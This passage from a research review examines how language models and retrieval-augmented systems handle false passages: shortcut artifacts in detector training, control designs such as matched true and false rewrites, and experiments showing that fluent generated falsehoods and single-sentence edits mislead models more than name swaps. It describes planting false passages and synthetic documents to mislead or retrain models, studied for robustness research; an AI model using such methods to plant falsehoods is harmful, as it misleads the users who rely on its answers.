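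GPT-3.5 did little better than chance at finding the false passages. Flagging half of the passages at random would give a recall of 50% and a precision of about 15%, and GPT-3.5 scored almost exactly that on the generated TriviaQA passages. FiD did much better, although it knew far less about the subject. Without any documents, FiD could answer only 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions, while GPT-3.5 could answer 64.1%.

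FiD may recognise a wrong name more easily than it can recall the right one, and GPT-3.5 may have done poorly because the task was unfamiliar. But the discriminator processes each passage separately, so it can't detect that four passages disagree with a fifth. Without knowledge of the answer, it has to classify a well-written falsehood mainly by style, plausibility and the other features described above.

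Hong and colleagues' passages have the same pairing as the example of 1,000 passages, because GPT models wrote all the altered ones and the originals are unchanged text from Wikipedia. The instruction to use "a completely different style than the original document" probably makes the problem worse. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the test passages, so the discriminator still worked when the generating model changed. But both models came from OpenAI and received essentially the same prompt.

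A discriminator can also get a high F1 by flagging every passage that originally contained an alterable answer, without judging whether the answer is correct. At the highest alteration rate for Natural Questions, 453 of 1,280 passages were altered, out of about 615 that could have been. Flagging all 615 would catch every altered passage with a precision of 74%, for an F1 of about 85. The discriminator's F1 on generated passages was 80.6, which is less impressive by comparison. Its precision was much higher than 74%, though, so it wasn't simply following this rule.

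Hong and colleagues trained a separate system for each alteration rate and tested it at the same rate. Each discriminator could therefore learn from training what share of the test passages would be false, information that isn't available to a system searching the web.

### Does success on TriviaQA rule out shortcuts?

Hong and colleagues trained their discriminator only on Natural Questions, and it still improved FiD's answers to TriviaQA questions with swapped passages. They take this as evidence that the discriminator "does not rely on shortcuts or memorization". The result does make memorisation unlikely, because the questions were new to the discriminator.

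The test on TriviaQA is much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the same retriever supplied Wikipedia passages for both datasets and the same program swapped the names. A discriminator that learned to look for mismatched surnames or unlikely names could apply the same rule to TriviaQA. A test can rule out a shortcut only if the artifact the shortcut depends on is absent from the test passages or equally common in true and false ones.

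The results for generated passages give more reason for doubt. From Natural Questions to TriviaQA, recall fell by 3.5 points for swapped passages but by 21.6 points for generated ones, to 83 of 199. If the main cause were a lack of trivia knowledge, recall should have fallen by a similar amount for both. The generated passages came from different OpenAI models for the two datasets, and the TriviaQA prompt had three added examples. Either change could have altered the style enough to weaken a shortcut. But the results come from one small sample, and separate discriminators handled the two kinds of passage.

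The improvement in answers also doesn't show whether the discriminator checks facts or recognises GPT-4's style. With 35% of the TriviaQA passages rewritten, adding the discriminator's verdicts to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's exact match from 43.0 to 53.1, but correct verdicts would help equally in either case. Hong and colleagues report no test in which GPT-4 rewrote a passage and kept the correct answer, so it is unclear how often the discriminator would reject a true passage for its style.

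They concede that their generated passages may still be "synthetic and artifactual", citing *Under the Surface* (2024). That paper compared several kinds of model-generated data, from simple labels to free text, with human data. It found that generated data could match human performance on benchmarks and still differ from human data in less obvious ways, especially on complex tasks. The comparison didn't cover false passages, but it is a reason not to treat a good benchmark score as proof that a dataset is realistic.

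### Do newer models recognise synthetic text?

FiD had to learn from examples which passages were altered. A more capable model may be able to recognise generated text without such training. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which used generated documents to train false facts into models, asked the original model to rate how synthetic the documents seemed. The model gave documents on most topics high ratings, often nearly as high as those for documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic.

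Revising the documents didn't solve the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, rated the revised versions as more synthetic than the earlier ones. The Llama models that the researchers trained rated the revised versions as only slightly more realistic. These models also rated documents on their own topic as more realistic than the original model had.

These ratings may partly reflect the documents' content. The documents support false claims, some of them outrageous, so a model could call one synthetic because it doesn't believe it. The models were also asked directly, and might not consider whether a document is synthetic when answering a user. The researchers warn that recognising a document as synthetic doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning the false fact. In robustness training, though, a model that can already recognise generated text could use that as a shortcut for identifying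 false passages if all the generated passages in its training data are false.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) is a benchmark for models that search for information. A system driven by GPT-5 writes both its true and its false articles, so authorship doesn't distinguish them. The false claims come with invented figures, studies and quotations to make them look credible. The researchers deliberately leave other clues. Several independent articles support each true claim, while a false one usually appears in a single source, and some sites are less reliable than others.

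The benchmark aims to measure a useful skill, checking a claim against other sources. But a model trained on such articles could learn to reject any claim that appears only once. That rule can fail on the real web, where dozens of pages may copy a false claim from each other and a correct claim may appear only in the original report.

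## How can one test for these shortcuts and remove them?

If a model wrote all the false passages in a test, a detector of machine-written text will appear to detect falsehoods. To separate the two, researchers need test passages in which authorship and truth vary independently.

### The two-by-two design

The test has four groups of equal size: true passages by people, true passages by a model, false passages by people and false passages by a model. A classifier that detects only whether a person or a model wrote a passage scores 50%, because half of the passages from each source are true. Any score above 50% must come from another signal.

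Overall accuracy hides a lot, so it helps to compute two more figures from the four cells. If a is the accuracy in a cell, the separation for one kind of author is

S = a(true) + a(false) − 100.

This score is 0 for a classifier that can't tell an author's true passages from that author's false ones, and 100 for a perfect classifier. The tilt is how much more often the classifier labels a model's passages as false than it does people's, averaged over true and false passages.

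The table applies these formulas to RoBERTa-large classifiers that Su, Cardie and Nakov trained on celebrity news. The separation and tilt are calculated from their results.

| Training articles | Accuracy | Separation, people | Separation, ChatGPT | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false, all by people | 81.7 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 5.7 |
| True by people; false by ChatGPT | 57.3 | 9.7 | 19.6 | 82.7 |
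| True by people; false half by each | 68.8 | 56.1 | 19.2 | 42.8 |
| True half by each; false half by each | 84.2 | 50.6 | 86.1 | −2.4 |

The balanced training set in the last row nearly eliminated the tilt. But the classifier trained on it was slightly worse than the one in the row above at separating people's false articles from their true ones. Nearly all of the improvement was on ChatGPT's articles.

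The prompts may explain part of that improvement. ChatGPT paraphrased the true articles but made up the false ones, and the two kinds also differed in length. A classifier could therefore learn to distinguish paraphrased articles from invented ones, which would raise its score even in a balanced test.

### One model and one prompt

To remove this difference, researchers should have the same model write the true and false passages from the same prompt, changing only the fact. For Victoria's Secret, they could give the model the Wikipedia passage and ask for a new version of about 100 words that names a given founder, running the prompt once with "Roy Raymond" and once with "John Thompson".

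Kehelella and Dutta's prompt already has a slot for the target answer. But it requires the model to keep everything else "exactly the same", so entering the true answer would produce little more than a copy of the original passage. Such a copy is a suitable control for their small edits, but not for passages that a model has rewritten entirely.

Tal Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, matched the prompts in another way. They had Grover, a model that generates news text, answer questions about CNN articles. People then discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labeled the rest true or false. The true and false answers therefore came from the same model and the same prompt.

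A classifier based on Grover distinguished Grover's true answers from its false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. When people's answers replaced Grover's true ones, accuracy rose to 83%. Even the 71% probably overstates how well the classifier judged truth, because length also helped to separate the answers. An answer counted as false if any statement in it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56% accuracy.

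### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input test removes information a model should need to judge the passage, then trains a new classifier on what is left. If that classifier still beats guessing on new examples, the remaining text contains clues to the label.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) applied such a test to FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. A BERT classifier that saw only the claims scored 61.7%, where guessing would give 33.3%. People had written many of the false claims by altering true ones, often using negations. In the training data, 83% of the claims that contained "did not" had the label "refuted".

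Some of that score could have come from prior knowledge of the facts. To check, the researchers trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors. It scored 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so prior knowledge seems to have contributed little.

They also built a test set in which the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. For example, they paired the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with evidence that he is English, then wrote a second pair in which both sentences call him American. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four combinations, in which every sentence appears once with each label. NSMN, a leading system, scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER examples but 58.7% on the new ones, where guessing gives 50%.

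When there are only two labels, as in most training on false passages, a model can classify more claims correctly from clues in the claim alone. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa classifier scored 79.1% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims without evidence, compared with 92.2% with it.

For retrieved passages, there are two versions of the test:

1. Hide the question and show the whole passage. A high score is ambiguous, because a classifier may know that Néma isn't the capital of France. Repeating the test with a classifier that has had no earlier training helps to rule this out.
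2. Show the question and mask the answer wherever it occurs. The classifier can no longer check the claim, so a score above chance points to the surrounding text.

Masking works best on rewritten passages. It can't detect the mismatched surname in a swapped passage, because it hides the founder's name and leaves "his wife Gaye Raymond" in both the true and the false version. Masking also leaves in any invented evidence, so a high score doesn't always mean the classifier is using style.

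### Holding out a generator

Another test is to run the classifier on passages from a model that wrote none of its training data. If accuracy drops sharply, the classifier had probably learned one generator's style. Even if accuracy holds steady, the classifier may still have learned features that different models' text shares.

A test on a held-out generator needs to include true passages from that generator as well as false ones. Otherwise, a classifier can pass by detecting machine-written text instead of false claims. This ability can easily carry over to a new generator. In *The Limitations of Stylometry*, a classifier built to recognise Grover's articles also distinguished GPT-2 XL's text from human text with 90% accuracy, before any training on GPT-2 XL. Training on examples from GPT-2 XL raised this to only 94%.

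Using several generators and prompts in training only partly removes these shortcuts. It makes the quirks of any one model less useful to a classifier, but the classifier can still rely on traits that all the models share.

### Moving the misleading text

A researcher can also keep the wording and change where the misleading text appears. Jia and Liang's results did not show whether their model had relied on the position of the added sentence or on its made-up answer. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the two shortcuts separately with a stronger reading model. The table gives F1 scores.

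| Training data | End, usual answers | Beginning, usual answers | Beginning, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Sentence always at the end, usual answers | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| Random position, varied answers | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

Moving the sentence lowered the score of the model in the second row by 27.6 points, and changing the made-up answers lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the more important shortcut.

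The third row shows the effect of removing both. Wang and Bansal put each sentence at a random point in the paragraph and drew its answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type. Scores then hardly depended on the sentence's position or answer, although F1 on ordinary questions fell from 84.7 to 83.5. Always placing the sentence at the beginning didn't help, because the model then scored 79.8 when the test sentence was at the beginning but 60.2 when it was at the end.

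Placing the added sentence at random doesn't teach a model to understand it. Wang and Bansal also gave their model information about which words were synonyms or antonyms, but the best version still took its answer from the added sentence in 46 of the errors they examined. All the added sentences came from the same kind of program, which makes them by reworking the question.

In a RAG system, the equivalent remedy is to shuffle the retrieved passages or show each list in more than one order. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues tested each pair of conflicting tables in both orders, so a preference for the first table couldn't determine the average result. A program can also make the format uniform by removing headings, cutting passages to 100 words and standardising punctuation, but it should treat true and false passages alike. A drop in accuracy after this step would reveal a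 shortcut based on format.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

The two passages in a minimal pair differ in only one fact, so style and length can't explain a difference in the model's verdicts. The fairest score counts a pair only if the model judges both passages correctly. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that calls every passage true scores 0%, although its ordinary accuracy would be 50%.

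Wikipedia's edit history contains many such pairs written by people. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 (35%) involved a change of fact. One edit changed the number of Prius cars sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators then wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes, such as the claim that more than 5 million Prius cars had been sold.

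A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict with the evidence in only 56% of these cases. Adding the new pairs to its training data raised this to 86%. Researchers still use the dataset, VitaminC. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) takes 5,227 pairs from its test data in which changing just a number in the evidence reverses the correct verdict.

These pairs remove most artifacts, but they teach a model to follow the evidence even when it is false, because the label records only whether the sentence supports the claim. Most pairs also use a single sentence as evidence, so they give the model no practice with long passages full of invented detail.

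### Rewriting the true passages

The most direct remedy for an authorship shortcut is to add true passages written by a model to the training data. Su, Zhuo and colleagues did this for ten classifiers, using ChatGPT's paraphrases of true news. On celebrity news, the share of such paraphrases that RoBERTa-large accepted as true rose from 24.2% to 90.7%, and the share of false articles written by people that it caught rose from 78.0% to 84.5%. All ten classifiers improved on both measures.

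The before-and-after comparison leaves out human-written true articles, and the table from Su, Cardie and Nakov suggests that accuracy on these may have fallen. In their experiments, replacing half of the human-written true articles with paraphrases raised accuracy on human-written false articles from 75.4% to 84.0%, but lowered it on human-written true articles from 80.7% to 66.6%. The classifier had become more likely to call any human-written article false. Su, Zhuo and colleagues added paraphrases instead of replacing articles, so accuracy on true articles may have fallen less in their case.

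Balance in one collection doesn't guarantee balance in another either. When Su, Cardie and Nakov tested the balanced classifier on political news, it accepted only 22.2% of the true articles by people. Those articles were about ten times as long as the false ones by people, while in the celebrity news the two were similar in length. The political set has only 194 true articles by people, but a drop of 44 points is too large to be chance.

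### Matching length and word probability

A researcher can easily match length by cutting every passage to the same number of words. To match word probability in a swap, the researcher can choose a substitute that a language model finds about as likely as the original name. For example, Leslie Wexner would be a better substitute than Perez Hilton for the founder of Victoria's Secret.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry*, researchers removed some negations from *New York Times* articles and added the same number in places where GPT-2 Medium assigned "not" or "no" a high probability. The classifier scored 53% with two changes per article and 65% with ten.

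Matching probabilities this closely can make some labels wrong. People missed many of the altered articles, but the researchers examined these and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Some passages labeled "false" were therefore probably still true.

### Correcting for shortcuts during training

When researchers can't rebuild the data, they can change how much each example counts. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gives more weight to examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims that contain "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy on the test with crossed pairs from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered it on ordinary FEVER examples from 86.2% to 84.6%.

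*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains a claim-only model alongside the main one. The more successful version, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model learns little from examples whose label can be predicted from the claim alone. This raised accuracy on the crossed pairs by 9.8 points.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a model to avoid shortcuts that researchers need not know in advance. A small, weak model learns the easy patterns, and the main model learns to do without them. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the crossed pairs but fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on ordinary examples.

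The same methods could use a model that sees only the passage, with its answer masked. Leaving the answer visible would be riskier, because that model might recognise false claims from its own knowledge, and the main model would then have less reason to use the same knowledge.

### Controls in recent RAG training

No RAG training study from 2025 or 2026 appears to pair its false rewrites with matched true ones. *RbFT* (2025) uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to choose a wrong answer and rewrite the retrieved documents to fit it. Its other unhelpful documents are real text, taken from low in the search results or at random from the whole collection. Signs of machine authorship therefore point to the false rewrites.

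*DACL-RAG* (2025) comes closer because it also rewrites documents to include the correct answer. But it uses these documents as easy examples at the start of training and saves the counterfactual documents for the hardest stage. The two kinds of rewritten documents don't form matched pairs.

At the price per example of *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, 100,000 true rewrites would cost about $300, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Researchers would also have to rewrite some passages that contain no answer, because otherwise a model could still learn to treat unrewritten text as safe.

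### Claims with no internal sign of falsehood

Some falsehoods can't be detected even with perfect controls. Suppose a passage says a small retailer opened in 1979, when it opened in 1977. If the true and false versions are otherwise identical and the model has never learned the date, nothing in the passage shows which is right. On such pairs, a classifier that sees one passage at a time should score 50%, and a higher score would mean an artifact remains.

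The reader then needs other passages or its own knowledge. In the Grover experiments, a volunteer who judged the generated answers from the text alone reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the exact difference is uncertain.

In *Cited but Unused* (2026), some models reported the value in an altered passage, objected that the source seemed wrong and gave the true value from memory. This response would be hard to produce with a shortcut, because an artifact could reveal the alteration but couldn't supply the true value. The response never occurred in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, occurred once at 7 billion and made up about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B.

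Researchers can also test whether a discriminator that sees each passage separately uses the underlying model's knowledge of the facts. They ask the model each question without documents, then compare the share of false passages the discriminator detects on questions the model could answer with the share on questions it couldn't. If the two rates are about the same, the discriminator probably isn't using that knowledge.

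## Do more realistic passages mislead models more?

A coherent false passage often misleads a language model more than a passage with a swapped name, but not always. The outcome depends on what the model already knows, which other passages it receives and how its instructions are worded. Generated passages also differ from swapped ones in more than coherence, so coherence may not be the only cause of a difference in results.

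### One false passage at a time

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had eight models answer questions from memory, then gave each model a passage that contradicted its answer and told it to answer from the passage. The model could choose its original answer, the passage's answer or "Uncertain". A program made the swapped passages by taking the model's explanation of its original answer and replacing the answer with a random name of the same type. ChatGPT wrote the generated passages as new text supporting a different answer.

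With swapped passages, the models tended to keep their original answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. With generated passages, they mostly adopted the new answer. In a further test with two generated passages instead of one, the models kept their original answer on only 1.7% (Vicuna-7B) to 15.8% (PaLM 2) of the PopQA questions.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to clues that a swap leaves in the passage. One of their swapped passages reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C., which both the monument and the mention of the USA suggest. Larger models resisted swapped passages more than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they are more sensitive to incoherent text.

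The two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence, however. The program could replace a capital with any place, while ChatGPT's passages replaced it with another capital. The generated passages also had to pass a check that they supported their answer, and Xie and colleagues describe no such check for the swapped ones. Some of ChatGPT's passages argued for the correct answer, so some of the changed answers were corrections. Machine authorship can't explain the difference in results, because language models wrote the text of both kinds of passage.

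The one-sentence texts that Basmov and colleagues used have little room for leftover clues. Llama 2 and Mixtral nearly always gave the changed answer, as one would expect if only such clues protected models from swaps. But GPT-3.5 often did not, so some models resist a false claim even when it fits its context.

Generated passages can also make a model confident in the wrong answer. Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which Llama 2 7B adopted a generated passage's answer, and in 91.3% of them the model gave that answer a probability of at least 95%. Longpre and colleagues found that their reader was less confident after a swap in 64% to 74% of cases, depending on the dataset, and suggested that a system could decline to answer when its confidence is low. Doing so would probably prevent few of the errors that generated passages cause.

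### Answers of the wrong type

If odd passages mislead models less, absurd replacement answers should mislead them least. The type-swap test by Longpre and colleagues partly confirms this. When a name replaced a number or date, their reader model usually kept the original answer if it had seen that answer in training. It kept the original answer less often when a number or date replaced a name.

In other cases, the reader gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers to type-swapped passages. The reader made up 65% of them, a larger share than for ordinary swaps, and took another 22.5% from an unrelated phrase in the passage. When one altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the reader answered "the oiled bird" instead of "The Crazy Chicken".

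A model can therefore reject the answer in an absurd passage and still get the question wrong if it doesn't know the correct answer.

### True and false passages together

A generated passage is less persuasive when another passage contradicts it. Xie and colleagues gave the models different mixtures of passages that supported and contradicted their original answers. The table shows how often the models kept their original answers on PopQA, as a percentage of the cases in which they chose either the original answer or the contradicting one. The averages cover all eight models.

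| Model | 0 supporting, 2 contradicting | 1 supporting, 2 contradicting | 1 of each | 2 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 75.7 |
| Average of all eight | 5.3 | 33.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 |

Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong confirmation bias, meaning that models favor evidence that supports the answer they already had. GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time even when more passages contradicted it than supported it. When it saw one passage on each side, it kept its answer on about 80% of the questions about the most popular subjects.

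The evidence of bias is weaker for the other models. A model that picked a passage at random and copied its answer would score 0, 33, 50 and 50 in the four columns, and the averages are close to these scores except in the last column. ChatGPT was slightly biased toward the contradicting passage when given one of each. The last column also differs from the others in more than the number of passages, because the added passages included text from Wikipedia.

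The order of the passages can affect a model's final answer more than its original answer does. Given one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B kept that answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last. For GPT-4, the difference between the two orders was less than two percentage points. A comparison of swapped and generated passages therefore needs to put both in the same positions.

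### Exact match in a retrieved list

Hong and colleagues tested both kinds of passage in lists of five documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The table gives exact-match scores on the same 256 questions from Natural Questions. For the last two columns, they prompted GPT-3.5 to find and ignore the altered passages before answering.

| Passages altered | FiD, swapped | FiD, generated | GPT-3.5, swapped | GPT-3.5, generated | GPT-3.5 warned, swapped | GPT-3.5 warned, generated |
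|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| 15% | 44.5 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
| 25% | 41.8 | 39.1 | 31.3 | 23.8 | 28.9 | 28.5 |
| 35% | 28.1 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 19.5 |

Without a warning, GPT-3.5 did worse with generated passages than with swapped ones at every rate. At 15% the difference was 11.7 points, or 30 questions. GPT-3.5 answered 32.0% of these questions correctly without any documents, so retrieval with generated passages lowered its score even at the lowest rate. With swapped passages, its score didn't fall below that until a quarter of the passages were altered.

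FiD shows no such pattern. It answered 16 more questions correctly with generated passages than with swapped ones at the 15% rate, seven fewer at 25% and one more at 35%. Its average score over the three rates was 38.1 with swapped passages and 39.5 with generated ones.

The contrast may come from how many questions each reader could answer on its own. FiD could answer only 12.1%, so it usually needed a passage that still contained the true answer. Without one, it would get the question wrong however convincing the false passage was. GPT-3.5 could answer more on its own, so there were more correct answers that a persuasive passage could change. This doesn't explain why FiD did better with generated passages at the 15% rate, but a difference of 16 questions could be partly chance.

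For GPT-3.5, the warning shrank the gap between the two kinds of passage from 11.7, 7.5 and 6.7 points to 1.6, 0.4 and 2.0. GPT-3.5 could hardly identify the altered passages, so the warning probably made it rely less on the documents in general. How much more a generated passage misleads a model therefore depends partly on how much the prompt encourages the model to trust its documents.

Realism also affected how much training helped. At the 35% rate, adding the discriminator raised FiD's exact match by 10.2 points on swapped passages but by only 1.6 on generated ones, even though each version had trained on the kind of passage it was tested on. The discriminator still detected most of the generated passages, so recognising a false passage evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

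### Detail, directness and completeness

A generated passage usually gives reasons for its false answer, and these can mislead a model even if the passage's coherence doesn't. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT one passage supporting the answer it gave without any passage and another supporting a contradicting answer, then replacing one of them with its bare answer. With both full passages, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When that answer appeared without its supporting detail, ChatGPT chose it only 18.8% of the time. Reducing the other passage to a bare answer made almost no difference, because ChatGPT already gave that answer without a passage.

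How the evidence is divided also affects which account a model accepts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, Xie and colleagues split the passage that ChatGPT had relied on into separate items without changing the facts. ChatGPT then switched to the opposing passage, which was still whole, in 38.2% of the examples. A model may therefore accept a false account given in one piece over a true one that it has to assemble from several documents.

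Generated text may also be easier for models to use because its wording is closer to the question's. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models generated and retrieved passages that conflicted, and found that the models tended to take their answers from the generated ones. Passages written by Llama 2 13B shared more words with the question than retrieved ones did, with overlap scores of 0.19 against 0.12 on Natural Questions and 0.32 against 0.18 on TriviaQA. Length can't explain the difference in overlap, because the two kinds of passage had average lengths within about 5% of each other.

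Completeness is another possible cause, because retrieved blocks often begin or end mid-sentence. To test this without changing who wrote the text, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* compared generated passages of similar length and similarity to the question. Some were complete, while others ended with a full sentence but left the account unfinished.

Hong and colleagues' swapped passages kept Wikipedia's broken endings, while GPT-4 wrote complete passages to answer the question. This difference could have contributed to GPT-3.5's results, and GPT-3.5 may also have favoured text from a related model. Neither factor can account for the results of Xie and colleagues, whose swapped passages began as the models' own explanations.

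### Do newer models behave the same way?

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models, including the recent Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In the simpler condition, the prompt contained one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. In the other, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false claim. The questions covered capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters.

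The table shows how often some of the models gave the false answer, in percent.

| Model | One false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 81 | 92 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48 | 94 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 44 | 75 |
| Ministral-3 Base 14B | 73 | 97 |

All 31 models gave the false answer more often after a full passage than after a single sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. The increase was often largest for the models that had given it least often after the single sentence. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave the false answer less than half the time after one sentence, but after a full passage it did so about as often as the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

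Unlike a swapped passage, a single sentence contains no leftover clues, so the higher resistance of large models here can't come from noticing incoherent text, the explanation Xie and colleagues suggested for their swaps. The large models also know more. Qwen3-Base recalled 28% of the facts at 0.6 billion parameters and 64% at 14 billion, and a model that doesn't know the true answer has little reason to resist a false one. Some models rejected the false answer but gave a third answer instead of the true one.

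To test whether length alone was responsible, Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence about a capital and the question. The rate for Pythia-2.8B jumped from 29% to 93%. Among newer models, the rate rose for a few and fell for others, including drops of 28.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 38.8 points for Ministral-3 Base 3B. In these models, a longer prompt alone can't produce the effect of a coherent passage.

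Repetition could still account for some of the effect. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made Pythia models of every size prefer it in 85% to 97% of cases, and a passage about a false capital is likely to name it several times. Fouilhé and colleagues tested repetition only on Pythia, so we don't know how much it contributes to the effect in newer models.

In some models, the form of the question had an even larger effect than the passage. After one false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-32B gave the true answer 2.1% of the time when the prompt ended with a question and "A:", and 95.2% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the model plain text to continue, without chat formatting, so the exact rates may not apply to a deployed assistant.

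In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a swap-like edit still works on commercial models. They changed one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer and tested 15 systems on questions that each had answered correctly without documents. They used a strict instruction, which told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a soft one, which let the model overrule them.

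The next table gives the share of TriviaQA questions on which the model adopted the wrong answer. The figures are averages over three versions of the test, with the answer near the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

| Model | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 22.7% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

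GPT-5.6 abandoned a correct answer on one question in five when told to trust the documents, so small edits still mislead strong models. Search-R1, which learned to use a search engine through reinforcement learning, often followed the false statement under either instruction. The results don't show whether its training caused this, because the systems differ in other ways too.

These edits were better than the random swaps of 2021. Human annotators checked a sample of 1,000 edited passages from all the datasets and judged 94.7% to be fluent, and 88.1% passed all four checks. None of the checks tested whether the rest of the passage fitted the new answer, so clues like the Washington Monument may remain.

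More plausible wrong answers didn't clearly make the edits more effective. For US medical exam questions, Zhou and colleagues used the exam's own wrong options, which are meant to tempt people who know the subject. GPT-5.6 adopted them in 21.4% of cases under the strict instruction, close to its rate on TriviaQA. The two sets of questions differ too much for the comparison to be a fair test of plausibility.

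Zhou and colleagues didn't test generated passages, so we can't tell from their figures whether coherent text would mislead GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 more often than an edited sentence does. It probably would, judging by the open models, at least when the false passage is the only one. A fair test would use the same question, wrong answer and position for both kinds of passage, and would vary the instruction, since a warning removed most of the difference for GPT-3.5.

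## How do naturally occurring errors differ from generated ones?

In these experiments, researchers planted a wrong answer and varied how convincingly a passage argued for it. Real documents rarely argue for a wrong answer so directly. Many mislead without making a false statement, and a search also returns a lot of text that neither supports nor contradicts any answer.

### Where real errors come from

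Real documents can mislead a model for at least six reasons:

- Outdated pages were correct when someone wrote them. A page that still names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services is an example.
- Honest mistakes happen when a writer misremembers a fact, misreads a source or copies somebody else's error. Calling Leslie Wexner the founder of Victoria's Secret would be a typical one.
- Selective framing uses true facts to suggest a false conclusion, usually by leaving something out.
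- Confusion of namesakes arises when a page is about another person or place with the same name, such as the George Washington who played jazz trombone.
- Satire is false on purpose, but its authors expect readers to notice. If the retriever returns only a block from the middle of an article, the model may never see the clue that it is a joke.
- Published model text contains facts that a language model invented and somebody posted without checking.

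For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts about US politics that show some of these problems. One true claim is that the economy added 500,000 jobs. A post retrieved for this claim mentions that official reports show new jobs, but it contains so much complaining about unemployment that it seems to deny the claim. Another gives accurate but lower figures for 2024, although the claim is about the 2000s. A search can also return a post with the right wording about the wrong politician, such as Harris instead of Clinton.

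Outdated pages, selective framing and pages about a different person or thing with the same name can mislead even if every sentence is true or used to be. A discriminator trained to detect altered text has no alterations to find in them. Among generated errors, entity substitution comes closest to an honest mistake, but a randomly chosen name is rarely one that people confuse with the right one.

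Errors in published model-written text are hard to classify as natural or synthetic. This text may have the same style as generated training passages, so a model that learned to detect machine authorship instead of errors would flag it, along with accurate pages written with a model's help. None of the datasets described below has separate labels for this kind of text or counts of how often each cause of error occurs.

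### What a search returns

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built from real claims and real web pages. It contains 1,329 claims and 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Of the claims, 1,105 come from fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Factly in India, and the other 224 come from a dataset about territorial disputes.

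The researchers collected the evidence for each claim in four steps:

1. Search for the claim on Google and Bing and keep the top 20 results from each.
2. Split the pages into blocks of up to 200 words, leaving out sentences that almost repeat the claim.
3. Score every block for relevance with a ranking model.
4. Choose the four best pages and join up to three of the best blocks from each, to a maximum of 300 words.

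They also added the fact-checkers' own summary, for a maximum of five pieces per claim. They tried to include at least two pieces older than the claim, because later pages may report the fact-checkers' verdict.

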